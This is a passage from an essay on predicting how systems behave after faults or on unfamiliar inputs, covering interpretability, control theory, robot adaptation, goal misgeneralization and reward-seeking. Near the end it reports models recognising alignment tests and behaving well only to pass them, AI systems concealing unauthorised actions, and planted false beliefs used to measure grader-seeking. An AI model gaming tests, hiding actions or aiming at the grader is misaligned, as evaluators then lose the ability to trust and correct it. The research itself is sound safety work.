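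They also trained a network on the same task. They could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm, because training had spread each comparison across many units. So they searched for a rotated set of coordinates, in which each new variable is a mixture of the old units, and found one where the algorithm again fitted the network.

Nobody can try every swap in a large language model, and no simple model fits one perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large language models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. One common score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. A score of 95% is an average over the swaps the researchers chose, weighted by how often they used each one. Accuracy could be much lower for a particular group of inputs,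 and the score doesn't cover faults outside the chosen swaps.

### One stuck unit

Suppose a hardware fault leaves the adding network's first unit stuck at 0. With inputs 2, 4 and 1, the units hold 0 and −6. Half their difference is 3, and the output is 4 instead of 7.

The simple model gives no forecast for this fault, because no value of S corresponds to the pair (0, −6). An interchange intervention would never have produced that pair, because it copies values from real runs, in which the two units always hold opposite numbers. Geiger and colleagues note the same restriction in their method, whose map covers only internal values that some input produces.

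More swaps of this kind wouldn't help. The table compares three networks that store the partial sum in the same two units but read it back differently.

| How the network reads the partial sum | Output for 2, 4, 1 | Output with 8 and −8 swapped in | Output with the first unit stuck at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the difference between the units | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| The first unit alone | 7 | 9 | 1 |
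| The second unit alone, with its sign reversed | 7 | 9 | 7 |

The same simple model is a perfect abstraction of all three networks. Testing it on every possible swap would give no basis for choosing between 4, 1 and 7. Copying only one unit from the source would distinguish the networks, but only by creating a mismatched pair, which the simple model does not describe.

If the fault holds both units at 0, however, the simple model works. A healthy network stores (0, 0) when a and b add up to 0, so the fault corresponds to S = 0, and the forecast of 1 is correct for all three networks. Whether the simple model covers a fault depends on the state the fault leaves behind, not on how much of the network it damages, and in this case breaking more of the network makes it easier to predict.

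A researcher who knows how the network uses its units can extend the simple model. In the network that takes half the difference, a first unit stuck at 0 always halves the partial sum, so the researcher can add an intervention that changes the rule for S from a + b to (a + b)/2. For the inputs 10, 2 and 5, the extended model forecasts 6 + 5 = 11, which is what the damaged network outputs. Its advantage over the damaged copy is that one new rule covers every input with that fault. But the researcher could only find the rule by going back to the detailed model.

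### Goal-level models have permitted interventions too

A goal-level model is also a simple causal model of a complicated system. In such a model of Dennett's chess computer, the variables are the position the computer takes to be on the board, its goal, and its move. The rule is that the computer makes the best move for that goal in that position.

In this model, the misplaced bishop counts as a change of belief, which is a permitted intervention, because some real position would have produced the same record. Suppose instead that the fault leaves a code in the bishop's square that stands for no chess piece. The record then matches no real position, much as (0, −6) matches no partial sum. The computer might treat the square as empty, or it might crash, and the opponent would have to look at how its program handles an unknown code to know which.

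Damage to the routine that compares moves changes the rule itself. A forecaster can add some damage of this kind to the permitted list by allowing the computer's competence to fall, as β does in the formula for the mouse. This works only if the damage makes the computer's play more random. If the damage makes the computer overvalue knights, for example, the forecaster needs a different rule.

Hochstein (2012), in *Minds, models and mechanisms*, defends a similar view of beliefs and desires in psychology. He classes descriptions of people's beliefs and desires as phenomenological models, which predict a phenomenon without breaking the system into parts. Critics had objected that these descriptions fail when people are in unusual circumstances, but Hochstein replies that this is normal for such models and no reason to abandon them. He quotes the philosopher Carl Craver on a model of how speakers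 form verb tenses, which might work perfectly in healthy people yet give "no insight into how the system will behave if something breaks".

Hochstein's goal-level models don't describe the inside of the system. A forecaster who uses one can ask what the system would do if it received different information from outside, but can't work out how an internal fault would change its beliefs. Someone who has found where the chess computer records the board can work this out for at least some faults. The range of faults that a goal-level model covers therefore depends partly on how much the forecaster knows about the mechanism.

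### Why internal accounts need behavioural tests

Finding where a trained network keeps such a record is difficult, and researchers can easily mislabel what they find. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't determine what an internal state is for without observing the system's behaviour in many contexts.

Research on whether language models represent truth is one example. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that learns to read some property from a network's internal activity. They train it on the model's activity for sentences they have labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". One prominent set of probes learned from affirmative sentences and then failed on negated ones, so they had not detected truth in general. Later work found a direction of internal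 activity that generalises to new statements, and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

Even a probe that labels every sentence correctly could give the same reading for belief and for what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating something as good enough to act on. A contractor might accept a cost estimate for planning purposes without believing it. Acceptance should vary with the practical stakes while belief should not, so Friedman and Duede suggest varying the stakes and watching what the system does. The distinction would matter to a forecaster because a system that only accepts a piece of false information might drop it when the consequences of an error become serious.

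Behaviour can also show researchers where to look for a mechanism. Friedman and Duede describe a case from neuroscience involving weakly electric fish, which find objects by sensing distortions in an electric field they generate. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. They then applied local signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

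*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more basic reason for testing. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance, so areas of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Similarly, several methods for explaining neural networks, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. In the adding example, the three ways of reading the units are such alternatives, and only an experiment for which they predict different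 results can decide between them.

But behavioural tests can also fail, and internal methods sometimes catch the failure. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that this only partly solved the problem, so the true rate in situations the model takes to be real could differ from both figures.

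Like the stuck unit, subtracting a pattern may leave the network in a state that no input would produce, so some of the 8% could be an effect of the disturbance itself. One way to check is to subtract unrelated patterns of the same size and see whether the rate also rises.

### How complete mechanistic accounts are today

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking each network into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, from what Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

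There are other reasons for the change besides difficulty. Lindsey writes that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and someone has to investigate why. Because the failure has already happened, the investigator knows the input and the output and can look for the internal cause. This is easier than predicting the effects of an unfamiliar fault from the system's parts.

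Complete accounts are hard to produce partly because the parts of a network that researchers can understand aren't quite the parts it uses. Many individual units seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activity as a combination of simpler features, but this loses some information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing how features affect one another requires autoencoders at several layers, which may degrade performance further. Methods have changed since then, but any forecast made from simplified parts is of little use if swapping them in changes the network's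 behaviour more than the fault does.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that this pessimism is mistaken because a network's own neurons are understandable without a second network to untangle them. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative responses, counted separately) have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed in small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

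Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers can study the network directly and avoid the losses that Bushnaq described, but they would still need to know how the neurons work together. In the adding example, a complete list of jobs would show the first unit storing the partial sum and the second storing its negative. That is true of all three networks in the table, so the list isn't enough to predict what any of them does when the first unit sticks.

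Lindsey says that translating internal activity into ordinary language has gone better, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on models in use, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. It starts with two copies of a language model. One learns to describe a snapshot of the original model's internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Both get a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the snapshot. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

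Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed their case studies with independent methods. A damaged network would be a harder test, because a fault may produce internal activity unlike anything in the describing model's training. That model would probably still write a fluent description, and a reader could not tell from the text alone whether it was accurate.

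## Which faults a goal survives: a heating controller and a damaged robot

When a unit sticks in the adding network, the total stays wrong because nothing in the network checks it. Many other machines work in a closed loop, which means they observe the results of their actions and can correct them. Such a machine may keep reaching its goal after a fault that its designers never considered. A heating controller is simple enough that we can work out which faults it can correct for.

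### One controller, four faults

Suppose the target is 20 °C and it is 0 °C outside. The room loses 0.1 kW of heat for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, so holding it at 20 °C takes 2 kW. The heater can supply up to 3 kW, enough for 30 °C. Every minute, the controller changes the power it requests in proportion to the measured error:

new power = old power + k × (20 − measured temperature)

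where k is a small positive number. The power stops changing only when the thermometer reads 20 °C, or when the heater reaches its limit.

A goal-level model of this controller predicts that it will bring the room to 20 °C. The table compares that prediction with what happens after four faults.

| Fault | Where the room settles | What corrects the forecast of 20 °C | What the forecaster has to know |
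| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heater at 70% strength | 20 °C | Nothing, since it is right | Nothing about the fault |
| Heater at 50% strength | 15 °C | A limit on ability: at most 1.5 kW | The heater's remaining output, the room's heat loss and the outside temperature |
| Thermometer reads 3 degrees high | 17 °C | A false belief: the room is 3 degrees warmer than it is | The size and direction of the error |
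| Correction reversed | 0 °C or 30 °C | A false belief: more power cools the room | The reversal, the starting state, the heater's limits and the heat loss |

With the heater at 70%, a request for 2 kW produces only 1.4 kW. The room cools, and the controller raises its request to about 2.9 kW, which produces the 2 kW the room needs. The temperature soon shows no sign of the fault, but the request is at 95% of its maximum instead of 67%. Someone watching the request could work out that the room will fall short of 20 °C if it gets colder than −1 °C outside.

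At 50%, the heater can supply only 1.5 kW. Adding this limit corrects the forecast only if the forecaster also specifies what the controller does when it can't reach its target. The goal "as close to 20 °C as possible" gives a forecast of 15 °C, while "20 °C, or else save electricity" would give a cold room. Both descriptions fit the healthy controller. They would also fit the damaged one when it is 5 °C outside, because 1.5 kW is then just enough to reach 20 °C.

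The thermometer fault is the easiest to account for. As long as the heater is powerful enough, the room settles at 17 °C however much heat it loses, so the forecaster needs to know only about the thermometer.

With the correction reversed, the controller cuts the power when the room is too cold and raises it when the room is too warm. If the heater is holding the room steady at 19.9 °C, the power falls to zero and the room cools to 0 °C. If the room starts at 20.1 °C, it ends up at 30 °C. Assuming that the controller is less competent doesn't help, because the forecaster would then expect errors scattered around the target. The controller acts as if it believed the heater were a cooler, but a sensible agent would drop that belief on seeing the room get colder as the power fell, so the forecaster has to add that this agent never learns. By then the forecaster has already had to find the reversed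 sign and trace its effects, so the goal adds nothing to the prediction.

### What has to be inside the controller

Three controllers that all hold the room at 20 °C under normal conditions respond differently when something changes, so watching the room before the fault could not have shown that a heater at 70% would be harmless.

| How the controller sets the power | Normal conditions | Heater at 70% | −5 °C outside |
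| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always requests 2 kW | 20 °C | 14 °C | 15 °C |
| Requests 2 kW plus 0.5 kW per degree of error | 20 °C | 18.7 °C | 19.2 °C |
| Keeps adjusting until the error is zero | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

The controller in the middle row reacts to the error but never removes it, because it adds extra power only while the room is too cold. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) traces this result to work at Bell Telephone Laboratories by the 1930s. Error feedback can shrink the final error only if the corrections are very strong. If the controller also contains a model of what generates the signal it must track, the final error is exactly zero, even when the properties of the parts drift within reasonable limits.

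Francis and Wonham (1975) showed in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* that these features are necessary as well as useful. They studied linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and asked what a controller needs to stay stable and accurate despite small changes in its parameters. Under the internal model principle, the controller must receive feedback from the quantity it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain a model of the process that generates the targets and disturbances.

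For a constant disturbance, such as steady cold outside, the model is only a memory of the previous power. When the error is zero, the controller's rule reduces to "new power = old power", which can hold any constant value. Engineers call this integral control. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes integral control as the clearest success of regulation theory, but says that demanding an exact copy of whatever generates more complicated disturbances is unrealistic in practice. The heating controller misses its target even when the air outside cools steadily by 1 °C an hour, which requires the power to rise by 0.1 kW an hour. If the controller adds 0.1 kW an hour for each degree of error, the room stays 1 degree too cold for as long as the cooling continues.

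*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses a home thermostat to explain that the internal model principle requires a model of the outside signals, not of the heater or the room. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues prove that a controller with such a model can be interpreted as reasoning about a hidden state of the world. In that interpretation, its observations never change its conclusions, so having such a model is weak evidence that the controller has beliefs in any richer sense.

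The principle also depends on its assumptions. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* calls it a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical conditions. Without some such condition the principle would be false, because a device whose output is always zero "regulates" that output perfectly but contains no model.

The principle gives forecasters a mechanistic reason to trust a goal-level model. If they know that the controller has a working integral term, they can predict without simulating each case that it will cancel any constant shortfall within the heater's range, whether the cause is a worn heater or an open window.

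### Four conditions for a forecast from the goal

The heating example suggests that a goal-level forecast will survive a fault under four conditions:

1. The error is visible to the system.
2. Effective corrections remain.
3. The part that compares the outcome with the target, and turns the difference into a correction, is intact.
4. There is time to correct the error before the outcome matters.

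Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives general reasons to expect limits on sensing, acting and timing. His law of requisite variety implies that a regulator needs enough different responses for the different disturbances it faces. For example, a photographer whose twenty subjects differ in distance and brightness needs a camera with at least twenty settings. The law also limits regulation to the amount of information that can pass through the regulator. Rain on a windscreen limits what a driver can see, and a stuck rudder limits what a helmsman can do. Ashby illustrated the limit on timing with a mouse that has to reach its hole before the cat's claws strike.

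He also showed that a regulator which detects disturbances only through their effects can never be perfect. A thermostat in a water bath can't respond when someone approaches with a cold flask, only when the flask is in and the temperature drops. The better it holds the temperature constant, the less information it receives about disturbances. This is consistent with the internal model principle, which concerns the error that remains once the system has settled. But it means a goal-level forecast can be right about where a system settles and still be wrong about how it gets there.

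Whether the weakened heater can warm the room to 20 °C depends on how much time it has. Suppose that warming the room by one degree stores 0.5 kWh, and that the heater starts at full power in a room at 0 °C. A healthy heater reaches 20 °C in about 5.5 hours, and one at 70% power takes about 15 hours. After 8 hours, the room with the weak heater is still below 17 °C. Corrections can also cause problems if the thermometer lags far behind the room, because the controller keeps adding power after the room is warm enough. The temperature may then swing back and forth without settling.

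The comparison must be intact because, when the correction was reversed, no simple change in the assumed belief or ability made the forecast accurate. Goal-level forecasts should therefore do worst when the comparison is not intact.

These conditions are hypotheses, and they can't all be necessary, because a system with spare parts may keep working without correcting anything. For example, the adding network that reads only its second unit still gives the right total when the first one sticks. The lagging thermometer suggests the conditions may not be sufficient either, unless "time to correct" also covers delays inside the loop. As with goals and competence, researchers have to specify in advance which conditions a fault breaks for the test to be fair. The same test could apply to a language-model agent that retries a failed command, or to a cell that adapts after losing a gene.

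A second loop can sometimes correct a fault in the first. Suppose a separate device reverses the sign of the correction whenever the measured error exceeds 5 degrees. With the original fault, the room drifts below 15 °C or above 25 °C, the device restores the right sign, and the room returns to 20 °C. The device can do this without identifying the fault, because it only has to detect that the error is too large and change something.

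### A robot that relearned to walk

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot with 18 motors a much richer version of this second loop. Before using the real robot, they searched for fast gaits in a simulation of the undamaged body. They classified gaits by the share of time each leg touched the ground, and kept the fastest one found for each combination. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits with predicted speeds.

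When the real robot slowed down, it searched for a new gait without diagnosing the damage. It chose a promising gait from the map, tried it, and estimated its speed with an onboard depth camera. It then revised the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones, so one failure could rule out a family of gaits. It stopped searching once a gait it had tried was faster than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

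The researchers tested six conditions, with 40 runs in each. They compared the median speed of the gaits the robot found with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait the robot found (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
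| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot typically needed about 66 seconds and eight trials. The method also worked for a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin after any of 14 kinds of damage. The arm usually succeeded in under 30 seconds.

Both gaits ran on the same body with the same damage, so "it will walk fast" was a good forecast only for the robot that could measure its speed and switch gaits. Even for that robot, nobody could have derived the figure of 0.17 m/s from the goal alone. Someone who knew which leg was missing could have forecast part of the solution by also considering what the robot could no longer do, since the gaits that still worked were among those that used that leg least. The study fits the four conditions but tests only some of them. The camera and computer stayed intact, and the robot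 could safely stumble for a minute. On a narrow ledge, it might have fallen in the first bad trial and been unable to try another gait.

### Robots with failed motors in 2026

Many researchers now train a neural network on simulated faults in advance, so that the robot can adapt while it keeps moving. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) did this for a 68 kg four-legged robot in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*. During training, a random motor weakened at a random moment. A second network, which scored the robot's performance, was given the identity of the failed motor, but the controlling network had to infer equivalent information from the robot's recent movements. Most of the benefit came from comparing two successive readings, a fiftieth of a second apart.

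The real robot kept walking on flat ground after one knee motor suddenly lost all power. In simulation, knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. They often made the robot switch to walking on three legs, whereas a leg with a failed hip motor could still help with balance. A forecaster who knew only the robot's goal and that one motor had failed would not predict this difference.

The closest parallel to the weak heater is a simulation study by Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*. They reduced robot joints to 70%, 50%, 30% or 0% of their normal strength. Their controller estimates each joint's remaining strength by comparing its last ten commands with the results. On Cassie, a two-legged robot, an ordinary controller scored 14.9 on flat ground, averaged over many combinations of weakened joints.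 Training with the same kinds of faults raised the score only to 16.9, while training with the estimates as well raised it to 52.1.

So an effective correction must exist, and the controller must be able to find it. The heating controller needs no diagnosis because its only useful response to cold is more power. A robot with twelve joints has many possible responses, and the right one depends on which joints are weak. It can find that response by trial and error, as Cully's robot did, or by estimating the damage. The estimates could also help a forecaster, because they explicitly record the controller's model of its own body. But they don't always help the robot, and the ordinary controller did at least as well in about 16% of the conditions tested on Cassie.

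Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, trained a fault detector that selects a specialist controller for each type of failure. A real four-legged robot crossed rocky ground on three legs, and moved over flat ground using only its forelegs when both hind legs were off. In simulation, the system's advantage over a single general controller grew with the severity of the fault.

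The training rewards also changed with the damage. The robot earned reward for keeping its body at a set height with no more than one failed leg, but not with two, when it might have to drag itself along. The goal of following the commanded speed therefore survives two failed legs, but the goal of keeping the body up does not. A forecaster who assumed that all the healthy robot's goals carried over would still expect it to try to hold itself up. A fault can also affect several goals at once. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that on a walking robot with an arm, a failed motor can affect both the robot's balance and what the arm can reach.

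These robots adapt much faster than Cully's, but their training included the kinds of fault they later faced, while his robot needed no list of possible injuries. In all these experiments, the faults affected legs, joints or motors and left the sensors and the controlling computer working. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on real hardware, and faults that affect sensors and motors together, to future work.

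## Unfamiliar inputs: forecasting from the goal a system has learned

The forecasts for the heating controller and the robots relied on goals that their designers had written down. A trained network may have learned a different goal that worked equally well in training. An unfamiliar input can reveal the difference even when no part has broken.

### Why training leaves the goal open

If two goals call for the same actions in every training case, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe how two networks with different weights can both score well in training and still behave differently on new inputs. Which one training produces depends on what this type of network learns easily, and partly on chance, such as its random starting weights.

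Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

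"It wants the coin" and "it goes to the end" are both goal-level forecasts. They assume the same skill and the same view of the level, but only the second correctly predicts what the agent does in the test levels. Suppose a forecaster starts out 90% confident that the goal is the coin and 10% confident that it is the end. Watching more training levels can't change these figures, because both goals lead to the same run. Suppose the agent then jumps past an easily reached coin in a test level. If this had a 5% chance under the first goal and a 95% chance under the second, the probability of the second rises from 10% to 68%. Another such level raises it to 98%.

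The description "it goes to the end" also fits two goals. The agent might be heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable.

| Goal the forecaster assumes | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved | Permeable end wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall |
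| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs through the wall |
| What the agent did | Ran to the end | Usually ran to the end | Ran through the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The training method produces two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. The critic doesn't choose the moves, so a researcher who looked inside the agent and took the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

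### How much variety it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin at test, and doing it in more levels helped further. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still touch it sometimes by accident, when it lay in the agent's path. The original agent missed the coin a little less often than such an agent would, so the coin had some influence on it. "It ignores the coin" was therefore a good forecast, though not exactly true.

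A little variety in training doesn't always have such a large effect. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese always placed in the top right corner. In testing, it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained other agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that heading for the corner still brings an agent close to cheese a few squares away, whereas moving right fails outright when the coin is in the middle of a CoinRun level. If so, a forecaster needs to know how badly pursuing the unintended goal worked in the unusual training cases, as well as how many of those cases there were.

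### Wrong goal or lost ability

Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal on new inputs, and CoinRun is the standard example. Shah and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralization with a loss of ability. In one of their experiments, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, another bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced that bot with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot too. It navigated the obstacles as well as before but kept losing reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost the ability to navigate well and got stuck near the top of the map.

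Under their definition, only the first failure is goal misgeneralization. The system must still have the capabilities the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit a different goal. The agent that followed the wrong bot did worse than one that had stopped working. It earned a substantially negative reward, while an agent that stands still or moves at random usually earns 0 or 1.

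This agent could observe its reward, so it could detect its error, and it had time to try another order. These are two of the conditions under which a goal should survive a fault. But the corrections it had learned kept it close to the other bot. A forecaster who had identified its goal as "follow the bot" would have predicted this behavior, but one who assumed that it would correct any drop in reward would not.

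The forecaster can't use either goal to predict what happens with the upside-down view. One option is to keep the goal and change the information, as worked for the mouse with the reversed sense of smell. An agent that mistakes up for down might well end up at an edge of the map, much as the reversed heating controller drove the room to 0 °C or 30 °C. But to predict which edge, the forecaster would probably have to know how the network uses each part of the picture, and knowing the goal would then add little.

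Langosco and colleagues propose separating the two kinds of failure by calculating how well two families of explanation account for an agent's path. In one family, the agent heads for some square of the grid, with occasional random moves. In the other, it is a "device" that reacts by fixed rules to whatever is directly in front of it. In tests on artificial paths, the probability of the goal-seeking explanation was over 99.9% both for paths that led to the real goal and for paths that led to where the goal used to be. It was about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. Like MEG, the measure detects the pursuit of a goal whether or not it is the right one. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, where it is also hard to list the candidate goals.

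The two failures can be hard to tell apart, even in CoinRun. An agent that wants the coin but recognises it only next to a wall would also run past it in the middle of a level. That agent would still have the intended goal but would be unable to recognise its target. The agent's behaviour at the permeable wall is some evidence against this explanation, since an agent looking for a coin beside the wall should have stopped there, but it doesn't rule the explanation out.

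The definition of a capability is supposed to settle such cases. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task in some setting if it would do the task well after a better prompt or a little extra training, relative to learning the task from scratch. Applying this to CoinRun would mean measuring how quickly the trained agent learned to collect coins in the new places. The experiment with 2% of the levels doesn't test this, because those agents met the moved coins throughout training and could have learned to recognise them at the same time as they learned to pursue them. Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional, and it doesn't specify how much extra training counts as a little.

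Another of their examples shows when the distinction matters to a forecaster. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. With one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and after the user replied "6" it answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking at least one question before answering. Alternatively, Gopher may have failed to notice that nothing was missing. Under either description, a forecaster would expect another pointless question about 7 + 1. But if the user adds that the expression contains no unknowns, someone who thinks Gopher failed to notice this should now expect an immediate answer, while someone who thinks it has learned to ask first should expect another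 question.

A system can also learn a goal that lies between the ones the forecaster considered. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Monsters were nearly always present in its 25-step training episodes, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" would have led to much the same behaviour. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, but less than it would have if it always preferred shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved as intended.

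### Predicting the goal from the training history

In all these cases, researchers identified the learned goal by watching the agent in the new conditions, which is too late for a forecast. Langosco and colleagues suggest that even before such a test, we can expect that a network is likely to have learned a goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it can be achieved more often. In one of their games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. At test, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it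 was carrying.

Such rules narrow down the candidate goals but don't always leave only one. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape generally mattered more to agents in a similar maze task.

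Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training with another object. Afterwards, each agent faced 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. The researchers gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

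so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance and a lead of 2 points an 88% chance. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.7% of those pairs. Nothing in training had required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically here, and mostly they didn't.

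The scores still come from watching the agent choose. Brown and Young forecast its choices from its training alone by simulating how a few numbers describing the agent's preferences would change as training rewards it for reaching each goal. They report that this predicts choices well, including for types of training they hadn't used to fit the method.

A simplified model shows why the order of training matters. Suppose an agent has one number for how much it values red and another for how much it values crosses, and it reaches a red cross with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(red + cross)). Each training step raises both numbers in proportion to p(1 − p). If both start at 0, p is 0.5 and the rate is 0.25. If earlier training has already raised "cross" to 3, p is 0.95 and the rate is 0.045, so the agent learns to value red less than a fifth as fast. It already reaches red crosses because they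 are crosses, so training has little left to correct. Brown and Young likewise found that when both training goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned to value the new one much less. Values from the first stage also persisted when the second goal no longer had those features. A forecast that an agent will pursue whatever it trained on last would therefore often be wrong.

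### Language models that aim at the grader

Much of the training of current language models is reinforcement learning (training by reward), and an automated grader often decides the reward. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to do what they intend behaves exactly like one that tries to satisfy the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call trying to satisfy the grader "reward-seeking". To measure it, they give the model false information about what the grader rewards and observe how its behaviour changes.

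The researchers train the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that treat a false claim as fact. They don't put the claim in the prompt because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Early trials, in which the documents described only one authority's preferences, failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was then trained on documents in which EU law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

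So the researchers now set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(users prefer single)

where logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The experiments also covered two other choices of coding style that don't affect whether the code is right, and used leadership and EU law as rivals to the grader.

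To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training had moved it only part of the way towards users.

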